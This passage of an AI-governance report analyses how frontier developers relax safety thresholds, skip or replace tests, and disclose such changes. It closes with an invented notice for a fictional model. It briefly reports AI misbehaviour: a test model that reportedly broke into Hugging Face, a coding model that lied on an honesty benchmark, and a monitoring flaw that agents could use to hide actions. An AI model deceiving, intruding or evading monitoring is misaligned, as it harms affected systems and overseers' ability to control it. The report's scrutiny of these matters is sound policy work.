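A narrow release also harms those it leaves out. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its limits will also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. If criminals already have another model that is nearly as good, every week of delay leaves those weaknesses open. This is a good reason to give more vetted defenders access quickly, but not a good reason to give it to everyone.

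Holding a model back from the public also does not reduce the danger from using it inside the company. OpenAI was only testing the model that broke into Hugging Face and had not released it. A developer that suspects its model of having dangerous goals needs to restrict training and internal use, which sets the developer back more than delaying a launch because it also slows down the next model.

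A hold needs a stated condition for ending it, or it may end when commercial pressure becomes too strong. Completing the missing test is a useful condition if somebody is building the test, but if nobody can say how to build it, the hold may last until the company gives up on waiting.

### Relaxing because a competitor has gone ahead

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the announcement drew criticism. The full conditions are stricter. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards. It may then change its safeguards for that kind of ability only if it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change,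 keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause has a reasonable argument behind it. Suppose 100 criminals want help attacking water systems, and a competitor has published a model that helps them without any filter. If OpenAI's model is no better at this, its filters may not stop any of the 100, because they will use the competitor's model. The filters could still hinder thousands of engineers who are trying to protect water systems.

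But the argument depends on the two models being about equally capable. If OpenAI's is better, criminals will prefer it, and removing the filter could turn failed attacks into successful ones. OpenAI would have to measure both models to find out, which a developer can't do if its test has stopped working. So a clause like this is of little use for a threshold nobody can test, at least if the company takes the clause's conditions seriously.

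The clause also makes sense only for misuse. A competitor's release of a model that may pursue its own goals does not make OpenAI's model safer. Two models that each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe create a total risk of about 2%.

A further objection is that companies with such clauses will lower their safeguards in response to each other. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor prevents two companies that both follow it from doing this endlessly, since each would have to stay above the other. But it still lets a company lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer in the world. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attacks and a competitor's stopped 20, the requirement alone would let OpenAI go down to 21. The only other limit would be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

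Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the company's safety advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they consider the existing risk from other developers' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't require a separate public acknowledgement when this risk affects their judgment. Even if OpenAI had never announced an adjustment, an outsider might therefore not know whether a competitor's release had led it to accept weaker safeguards.

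It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the clause when it rewrites the framework. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. That wording suggests additions, but OpenAI didn't mention competitors. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by mid-November. Until one does, the 2025 conditions are the best guide to what OpenAI has promised.

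### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It wrote that the old policy had partly worked, because the rules had led it to build better classifiers and other companies had adopted similar policies. But it also wrote that its tests couldn't settle whether models had crossed the thresholds, that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels.

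Anthropic could have kept the commitment on paper by defining the higher safeguards as something easy to meet, but it rejected this option because that would undermine the policy's intent. Instead, it promised to publish safety goals, grade its own progress, and issue Risk Reports every three to six months that discuss any gap between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a blunter reason. Gallagher reports that Kaplan told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

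Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, argued that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold would force a ruinous pause, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky didn't think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But the pressure can influence a decision most when no useful tests remain and the decision depends on opinion, as it did with the survey of 16 staff. Removing the automatic pause could lead staff to give more honest opinions.

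Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies could easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate safety commitments that hurt returns, even at a company that began with good intentions. On this view, Karnofsky correctly described the pressure on a company's assessors but was wrong to remove the pause. The company could keep the pause and relieve that pressure by having outsiders make the decision.

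Nathan Calvin, the critic to whom Amodei was replying, listed the dropped commitment among his reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argued more broadly that Anthropic can do more to raise standards across the industry if it stays at the frontier, and that it has voluntarily made many sacrifices for safety. Examples include the delay to the Mythos models and the delay, announced in November, to its next model's training.

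These examples show that a company can act cautiously without a binding commitment. They are less reassuring about the future, because the company can weigh the same considerations differently next time, and competitors can't plan around a pause that the company might not choose.

Gallagher, a strong critic of the change, agrees with much of Anthropic's diagnosis. She thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She wants somebody else to write the standards, much as a non-profit board writes American accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Dean Ball, another writer on AI policy, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but denies that only the companies are left to do it.

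Anthropic could have made a promise that was neither unconditional nor empty, such as to pause for a fixed period, perhaps three months, or until a competitor released a comparable model. Even OpenAI's clause is better in one respect, because it keeps the requirement in place until OpenAI announces an exception. If Anthropic continues when its old policy would have made it stop, its Risk Report may describe the gap in its safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't have to justify breaking a promise.

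### Redrawing a threshold that seems wrong

Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The footnote listed attackers that fell outside the security standard Anthropic was about to apply for the first time. Previously, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer had to stop a skilled employee stealing the model for money or an unskilled one bribed by a foreign government.

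This change made the standard easier to meet. If Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard in time, the change also relaxed the rule, because keeping the old standard would have delayed Opus 4.

The timing looks bad. Anthropic revised its policy seven times in the 980 days from September 2023 to late May 2026. If it had chosen the dates at random, there would be only about a 6% chance of a revision in the eight days before any particular release. The timing was probably not a coincidence, but that doesn't establish bad faith. Staff read the footnotes of a security standard most carefully when they are about to apply it, so that is when they would notice that it committed the company to more than anyone had intended.

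In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", meaning its account of who might cause harm and how. That could make the threshold stricter or looser. The public summary doesn't specify which, so readers have to work it out from the marked-up copy of the policy. The change came shortly before Anthropic made its Mythos-class models generally available, so it matters whether the revision changed how the company treated them.

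An outsider can ask which models a revision affects, and the developer can answer by applying the old and new wording to every model it has tested. If the new wording changes the treatment of several old models that proved harmless, the old wording was probably wrong. If it changes only the treatment of the model awaiting release, the developer should have to explain why it noticed the mistake at that point.

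Over a series of revisions, honest corrections should sometimes make a policy stricter, since there is no reason for all its mistakes to have been on the strict side. Anthropic's changes to its automated-research threshold went in both directions, which counts in its favour. A developer can also show good faith by protecting against the same danger in another way. For example, if a security standard no longer covers dishonest employees, the company could say what will stop them instead.

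None of these checks is conclusive, but a developer can avoid most of the suspicion by making the change earlier. If Anthropic had narrowed the standard in the same words six months before Opus 4, few people would have wondered about its motives.

When OpenAI redrew its categories in 2025, it limited formal thresholds to abilities that meet five criteria, one of which is that the ability can be measured. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without formal thresholds, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It also noted that building a nuclear weapon requires material that is very hard to get.

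The second reason is a good one because it means a model's advice would make less difference. The first is a reason to work with people who have access to the secrets, as OpenAI says it will, but it isn't evidence that the danger is smaller. Removing an ability's threshold because nobody can test it has the opposite effect to precautionary classification.

### When the test worked and the model failed

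xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly had a simple rule and a test that worked. According to Gallagher, its August 2025 framework didn't allow it to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI's explanation was that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that lying may be more dangerous in a model that acts for its users than in one that only talks to them.

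Gallagher writes for a group that campaigns on broken safety promises, so her figures are worth checking against xAI's framework and the model's safety documentation. If she is right, xAI had a test score well over its limit, so this was not a case of a missing test. xAI could have argued for a separate limit for coding models before testing this one, but making that argument after the result amounts to ignoring the rule.

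The 50% limit was also odd, since a model that lies nearly half the time would pass. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which left almost no margin for measurement error.

Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's policy calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When Gallagher's group asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson first said that those of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later that additional ones had confirmed it was safe. If Google did run additional evaluations, its fault was not being open about them.

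In both cases the company did not change the threshold but argued that the rule, or the need for a new test, didn't apply to its product, much as the Air Force did with the F-22.

### When relaxing is justified

A developer that can't test a threshold should decide what to do based on how much harm the model could do if its decision is wrong, whether the developer can withdraw the model, how good the substitute evidence is, and how long it would take to get the real test.

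The table uses OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is death or serious injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer can undo a release if the model runs only on computers the developer controls. Substitute evidence is good if it has a clear causal link to the danger, comes from several independent sources, and has convinced a reviewer whom the developer can't replace. A short delay means weeks, and a long one means many months or an unknown time. The table is a judgement based on the arguments above, and no developer or regulator has adopted it.

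| | Good evidence, short delay | Good evidence, long delay | Weak evidence, short delay | Weak evidence, long delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited harm, can undo release | Relax | Relax | Wait | Release to a few users |
| Limited harm, can't undo release | Wait | Relax | Wait | Assume the line is crossed |
| Severe harm, can undo release | Wait | Relax for vetted users first | Wait | Assume the line is crossed |
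| Severe harm, can't undo release | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Four of the table's 16 cells support relaxing the threshold, and all four require good evidence. A long delay makes relaxing more attractive only when the evidence is already good. Otherwise the developer would be using its inability to test the model as a reason to trust the model. Where the table calls for assuming that the threshold has been crossed, the developer must also have the safeguards for the next level or wait.

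The bottom row is stricter than the expected-loss rule, which would sometimes allow a release there but works badly for catastrophes.

Most capability thresholds concern severe harm, so AI developers will usually be in the lower half of the table. In February 2026, Anthropic had weak evidence about Opus 4.6's research ability and no better test coming soon, and it could have withdrawn the model after release. According to the table, it should have assumed that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic came close to this by writing the report required for a model that had crossed. OpenAI was in the same cell with GPT-5.3-Codex, whose autonomy it couldn't measure, and should have added the safeguards against misalignment. In August, the evidence about Astra was weak, but a few weeks were enough to improve it, so OpenAI was right to wait.

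The table has no separate column for a competitor's release, but a release can move a developer up the table if it means that one more model would add only limited harm. The developer has to show this with good evidence, including a comparison of the two models. The money the competitor will make in the meantime doesn't affect the developer's place in the table.

Developers can also move to a different row by changing how they release the model. If the potential harm is severe, a company that plans to publish a model's weights is in the bottom row and should wait for the test. If it offers the model through its own servers instead, it moves up a row and, with good evidence, can begin with vetted users. It can still publish the weights once the test exists.

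## How to disclose a changed threshold or a missing test

In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that for weeks it was unclear whether Google had tested its model at all. A few sentences from Google would have clarified whether it had good results it was slow to write up, bad results, or none.

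A developer that quietly changes a threshold similarly leaves outsiders guessing. Some laws now require an explanation, but they cover changed policies much better than tests that were never run.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

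A developer can therefore release a model under a changed threshold before explaining the change. Suppose it loosens the threshold on March 1 and releases the model on March 3. On a plain reading, it has until March 31 to publish the change. A court might decide that the old framework still applied until publication, but the text is unclear on this. A developer with good reasons for a change should know them before the release, so it would lose little by publishing them before the release too.

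The law also doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) notes, so a developer could describe almost any change as a clarification. The comparison suggested earlier would make a workable definition: a change is material if the old and new wording give different results for any tested model.

California law does not expressly require developers to report a skipped test. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it "conducted" under its framework, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A developer that planned five tests and ran four can summarise only the four. Readers could notice the missing test by comparing the summary with the framework, but only if the framework names the tests.

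Two other duties help a little. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So a developer breaks the law if it promises a specific test in its framework and skips it, and probably breaks it again if it then claims to have followed the framework. These duties also give developers a reason to be vague about their tests, since a promise to run "appropriate evaluations" is much harder to break.

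Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, so bad publicity would probably do more harm than the penalty.

Employees might also reveal a skipped test. Those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must normally share the concerns with officers and directors every quarter.

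An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. An auditor doing this would compare the tests a developer promised with the tests it completed. The enacted law does not require these audits.

If a model is used only inside the company, the public may learn nothing about a changed threshold or a missing test. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, but these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

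New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

### Reporting to a regulator instead

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the reports developers make directly to regulators under the European Union's AI Act. A regulator can see details that would be dangerous to publish and ask questions about them, but the public may not find out what the regulator thought of the answers.

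METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a policy based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice might look like, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code. The imaginary developer writes a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, and updates the report when the risks change materially. It reassesses the framework at least once a year and keeps a changelog. It publishes summaries where necessary.

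The example also lets the developer skip some assessments. The developer fully reassesses its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant about the model has changed since the last report, a more capable model is coming out within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

The exception for a model with a successor on the way makes sense if the successor replaces the old model. But if the old model stays on sale, users may have found new ways to misuse it that nobody has checked for. A developer that uses one of these exceptions should record which one and why, so that readers can tell an assessment it was entitled to skip from one it forgot.

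### Waivers for the government's own AI

The closest model for disclosing a missing test comes from the US government's rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to take certain precautions with "high-impact" AI, including testing a system before using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

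Under the memorandum as issued, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a precaution for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing that following the precaution would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must keep a central record of its waivers, report them to the budget office and publish a summary.

The finding about critical operations is fairly easy to make, and the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system. Still, the published summary gives outsiders a list of precautions that somebody decided to skip, which California's law doesn't provide. They can see if one agency grants far more waivers than the others, and ask why.

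An AI developer could keep a similar public list of the required evaluations it did not run. It should leave the list up even when it is empty, because an empty list is a claim that the developer ran every required evaluation, which somebody can later show to be false.

### Version histories and admitted lapses

Anthropic already does much of this for changes to its policy. It keeps every old version online, with the date it took effect and a short summary of what changed. For four of the seven revisions up to May 2026, it also links to a copy with the changes marked.

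Version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, is not one of the four. This is understandable, since a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, and Anthropic published its reasons separately. But readers need the most help with the biggest changes. After a rewrite, a developer could publish a table showing whether the new policy keeps, weakens, replaces or drops each commitment in the old one.

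Keeping these disclosures in one place would also help. Anthropic's determination that it had met its threshold for automated research appeared in a share-offering filing, where readers would not expect to find a safety decision.

Developers find it harder to admit breaking a rule than to announce changing one. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four lapses. Two of them, a late round of evaluations and the replacement of its autonomy tests, appear earlier in this report. The other two had more to do with the quality of the evidence.

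Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer, so the scores may have been too low. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely, and began tracking such gaps.

In the fourth lapse, Anthropic couldn't run a required evaluation. In one field, its tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer on training scale that its policy called for. Anthropic explained that its techniques couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence, so it had used observations and rough predictions instead. It then changed the policy to acknowledge the problem.

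This disclosure is fairly good because Anthropic identified the requirement, explained why it couldn't meet it and described the substitute. But Anthropic didn't name the field. A rough prediction may be fine for one ability and reckless for another, so readers couldn't judge how much the lapse mattered. They also had to accept Anthropic's view that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic disclosed the lapses together with the new policy that resolved them, so outsiders had no chance to argue for a different solution.

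A company that admits four lapses can look worse than a competitor that has never checked, which is a good argument for requiring all companies to report lapses. In the meantime, a company's staff are the people most likely to notice a lapse. In early 2026, Anthropic gave its staff more ways to report one, including a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

### Commitments that weakened without explanation

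*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It gives a quotation and the reasoning for each score.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so for many of the gaps, at least one competitor has already put a better practice in writing.

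Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time, without clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment unless companies publish change logs with reasons.

The percentages measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. The scoring took judgement, and the ideal behind the criteria comes from earlier work by some of the same people. These limitations matter less for the finding about weakened commitments, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy and check what was removed.

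However, a version history reveals a relaxed threshold only if the old version was specific. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "acceptable" without saying how to measure it. If a company's written limit on the annual chance of a catastrophe changes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, everyone can see that it has relaxed its standard. A company that promises only "acceptable" risk could make the same change in practice without changing its wording, so its version history wouldn't reveal it.

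### What outside reviewers can publish

An outside reviewer can report what a developer leaves out, if the contract allows it. OpenAI made two quite different arrangements in 2026.

From July 21 to August 11, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, each had one researcher examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

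A reader of that summary can't tell whether anything important is missing. But the reviewers did usefully disclose that they had not verified OpenAI's statement that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards.

Apollo Research got better terms in November. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can list the questions it couldn't assess and explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

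According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. So if an employee mentioned that a required test never took place, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. That would still show a journalist or a regulator where to ask.

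OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) Because these grounds are so broad, the list of unanswered questions may be one of the most informative parts of Apollo's reports.

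None of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. Any of them could find a skipped test, but only by accident. Transluce also can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Employees may be reluctant to help, too. thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about what they tell an assessor. The new protection in California's law covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to an outside evaluator.

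More of these arrangements are coming. In September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary pledge that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that, without uniform rules, evaluators face a power imbalance and possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator that bargains alone may agree not to mention redactions in exchange for access. If evaluators agreed on Apollo's terms as a minimum, a developer couldn't avoid those terms by choosing a more accommodating evaluator.

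A refusal to assess a model should also be made public. Apollo Research states on its *Scheming research* page that it "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6. Without that statement, readers might have assumed that Apollo had assessed the model and found nothing wrong.

### Reasons to keep details private

Some details are dangerous to publish. If a developer announces that it tested its filter with only 60 requests and lists the topics they covered, it tells attackers which topics to try. But the developer can disclose that the filter had less testing than the rule required without listing the topics. It can send the full version to a reviewer or a regulator, much as a live-fire waiver goes to Congress with a certification and a plan.

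California allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. That is a reasonable standard for any notice about a missing test. Keeping the original lets an investigator check later whether the redaction was honest.

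Developers have good reason to withhold training methods and the scores of unannounced models as trade secrets, but that reason is poor for the name of a skipped test, the direction in which a pass mark moved, or the date of the retest. A competitor could hardly use those details to build a better model. When Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report on the company's pace of progress, its argument about helping rivals was much stronger than it would be for an ordinary notice of a changed threshold or missing test, because the evidence concerned how Anthropic was speeding up its research.

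Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. To address this, researchers from METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises, where they were accompanied and used devices that never left the building. These precautions protect the company's secrets without limiting what the public can read, so a developer that has taken them has less excuse for publishing a summary with little detail.

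A harder objection is that if a leading developer announces that it has gone without a test, its competitors may do the same and cite the notice as a precedent. But they are likely to hear about it anyway, and a notice that describes the substitute evidence and the limits on use is a better precedent than a rumour. A competitor that cites the notice can expect people to ask whether it met the same conditions.

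Finally, developers may fear being punished for what they admit. Under California's law, a notice about a skipped test could be evidence that the developer broke its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, which seems to leave room for treating a promptly reported lapse as less serious than a hidden one. It would help if the Attorney General announced such a policy in advance.

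### A completed notice

The notice below is for an invented company, Northfield, and its invented model, Larch 3. It continues the earlier example of a test whose questions leaked online. Northfield publishes the notice two weeks before the release, so people can object while there is still time to change the decision. The company also gives customers a short version, just as doctors must tell patients when the evidence that a drug works comes only from animals.

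Northfield would most like to leave out the entry on the direction of the change. Larch 3 scored 65% on the full test and would have failed under the old rule. Northfield has a good argument that the score is misleading, but readers need to know the score to weigh that argument.

| Item | Northfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Test required | Before release, a model must score below 45% on 280 hacking tasks. Northfield considers a model dangerous if it can do 50% of them. |
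| Why Northfield has no valid result | In January 2027, staff found that solutions to 240 of the tasks had been online since October, before Larch 3 finished training. Larch 3 solved 170 of these (71%), but may have remembered the solutions. Northfield was not checking for leaks and now does so every week. |
| Substitute evidence | Larch 3 solved 12 of the 40 tasks that did not leak (30%). An outside security firm also used it in 60 attempts to break into a copy of a company network, and none succeeded. |
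| Old and new pass marks | Old: below 45% on 280 tasks. New: below 37% on 40 tasks. The new mark is lower because the typical error is about 8 points with 40 tasks, compared with 3 points with 280. |
| Direction of the change | Looser for Larch 3, which scored 65% on all 280 tasks and would have failed the old rule. Stricter for a model that scores between 37% and 45% on tasks it has not seen. |
| Remaining uncertainty | At 95% confidence, Larch 3 could do up to 43% of new tasks of this kind, and up to about 5% of break-in attempts could succeed. Attackers with better tools might do better. The 40 tasks could be easier than the rest, but Larch 2, which Northfield trained before the leak, did about equally well on both groups (9 of 40 and 58 of 240). |
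| Approval and dissent | The board's safety committee approved the change by 4 votes to 1 on February 22, after written advice from the test team. The dissenting member wanted to wait for new tasks, because Northfield should have found the leak sooner. |
| Outside review | The reviewer saw all the results. It could not assess whether the training data contained reworded versions of the 40 tasks. The public notice omits the tasks and the weak points of the network, which the reviewer states did not affect its conclusions. |
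| Limits on use | Only vetted security firms may use Larch 3, and only on Northfield's servers. Northfield will not publish the weights. The approval covers this version with its current tools and ends if either changes in a way that could matter. |
| Retest | By June 30, 2027, with 240 new tasks. If Northfield misses the date or Larch 3 fails, Northfield will withdraw access. |
| Dates | Published February 24, 2027. Release planned for March 10, 2027. |
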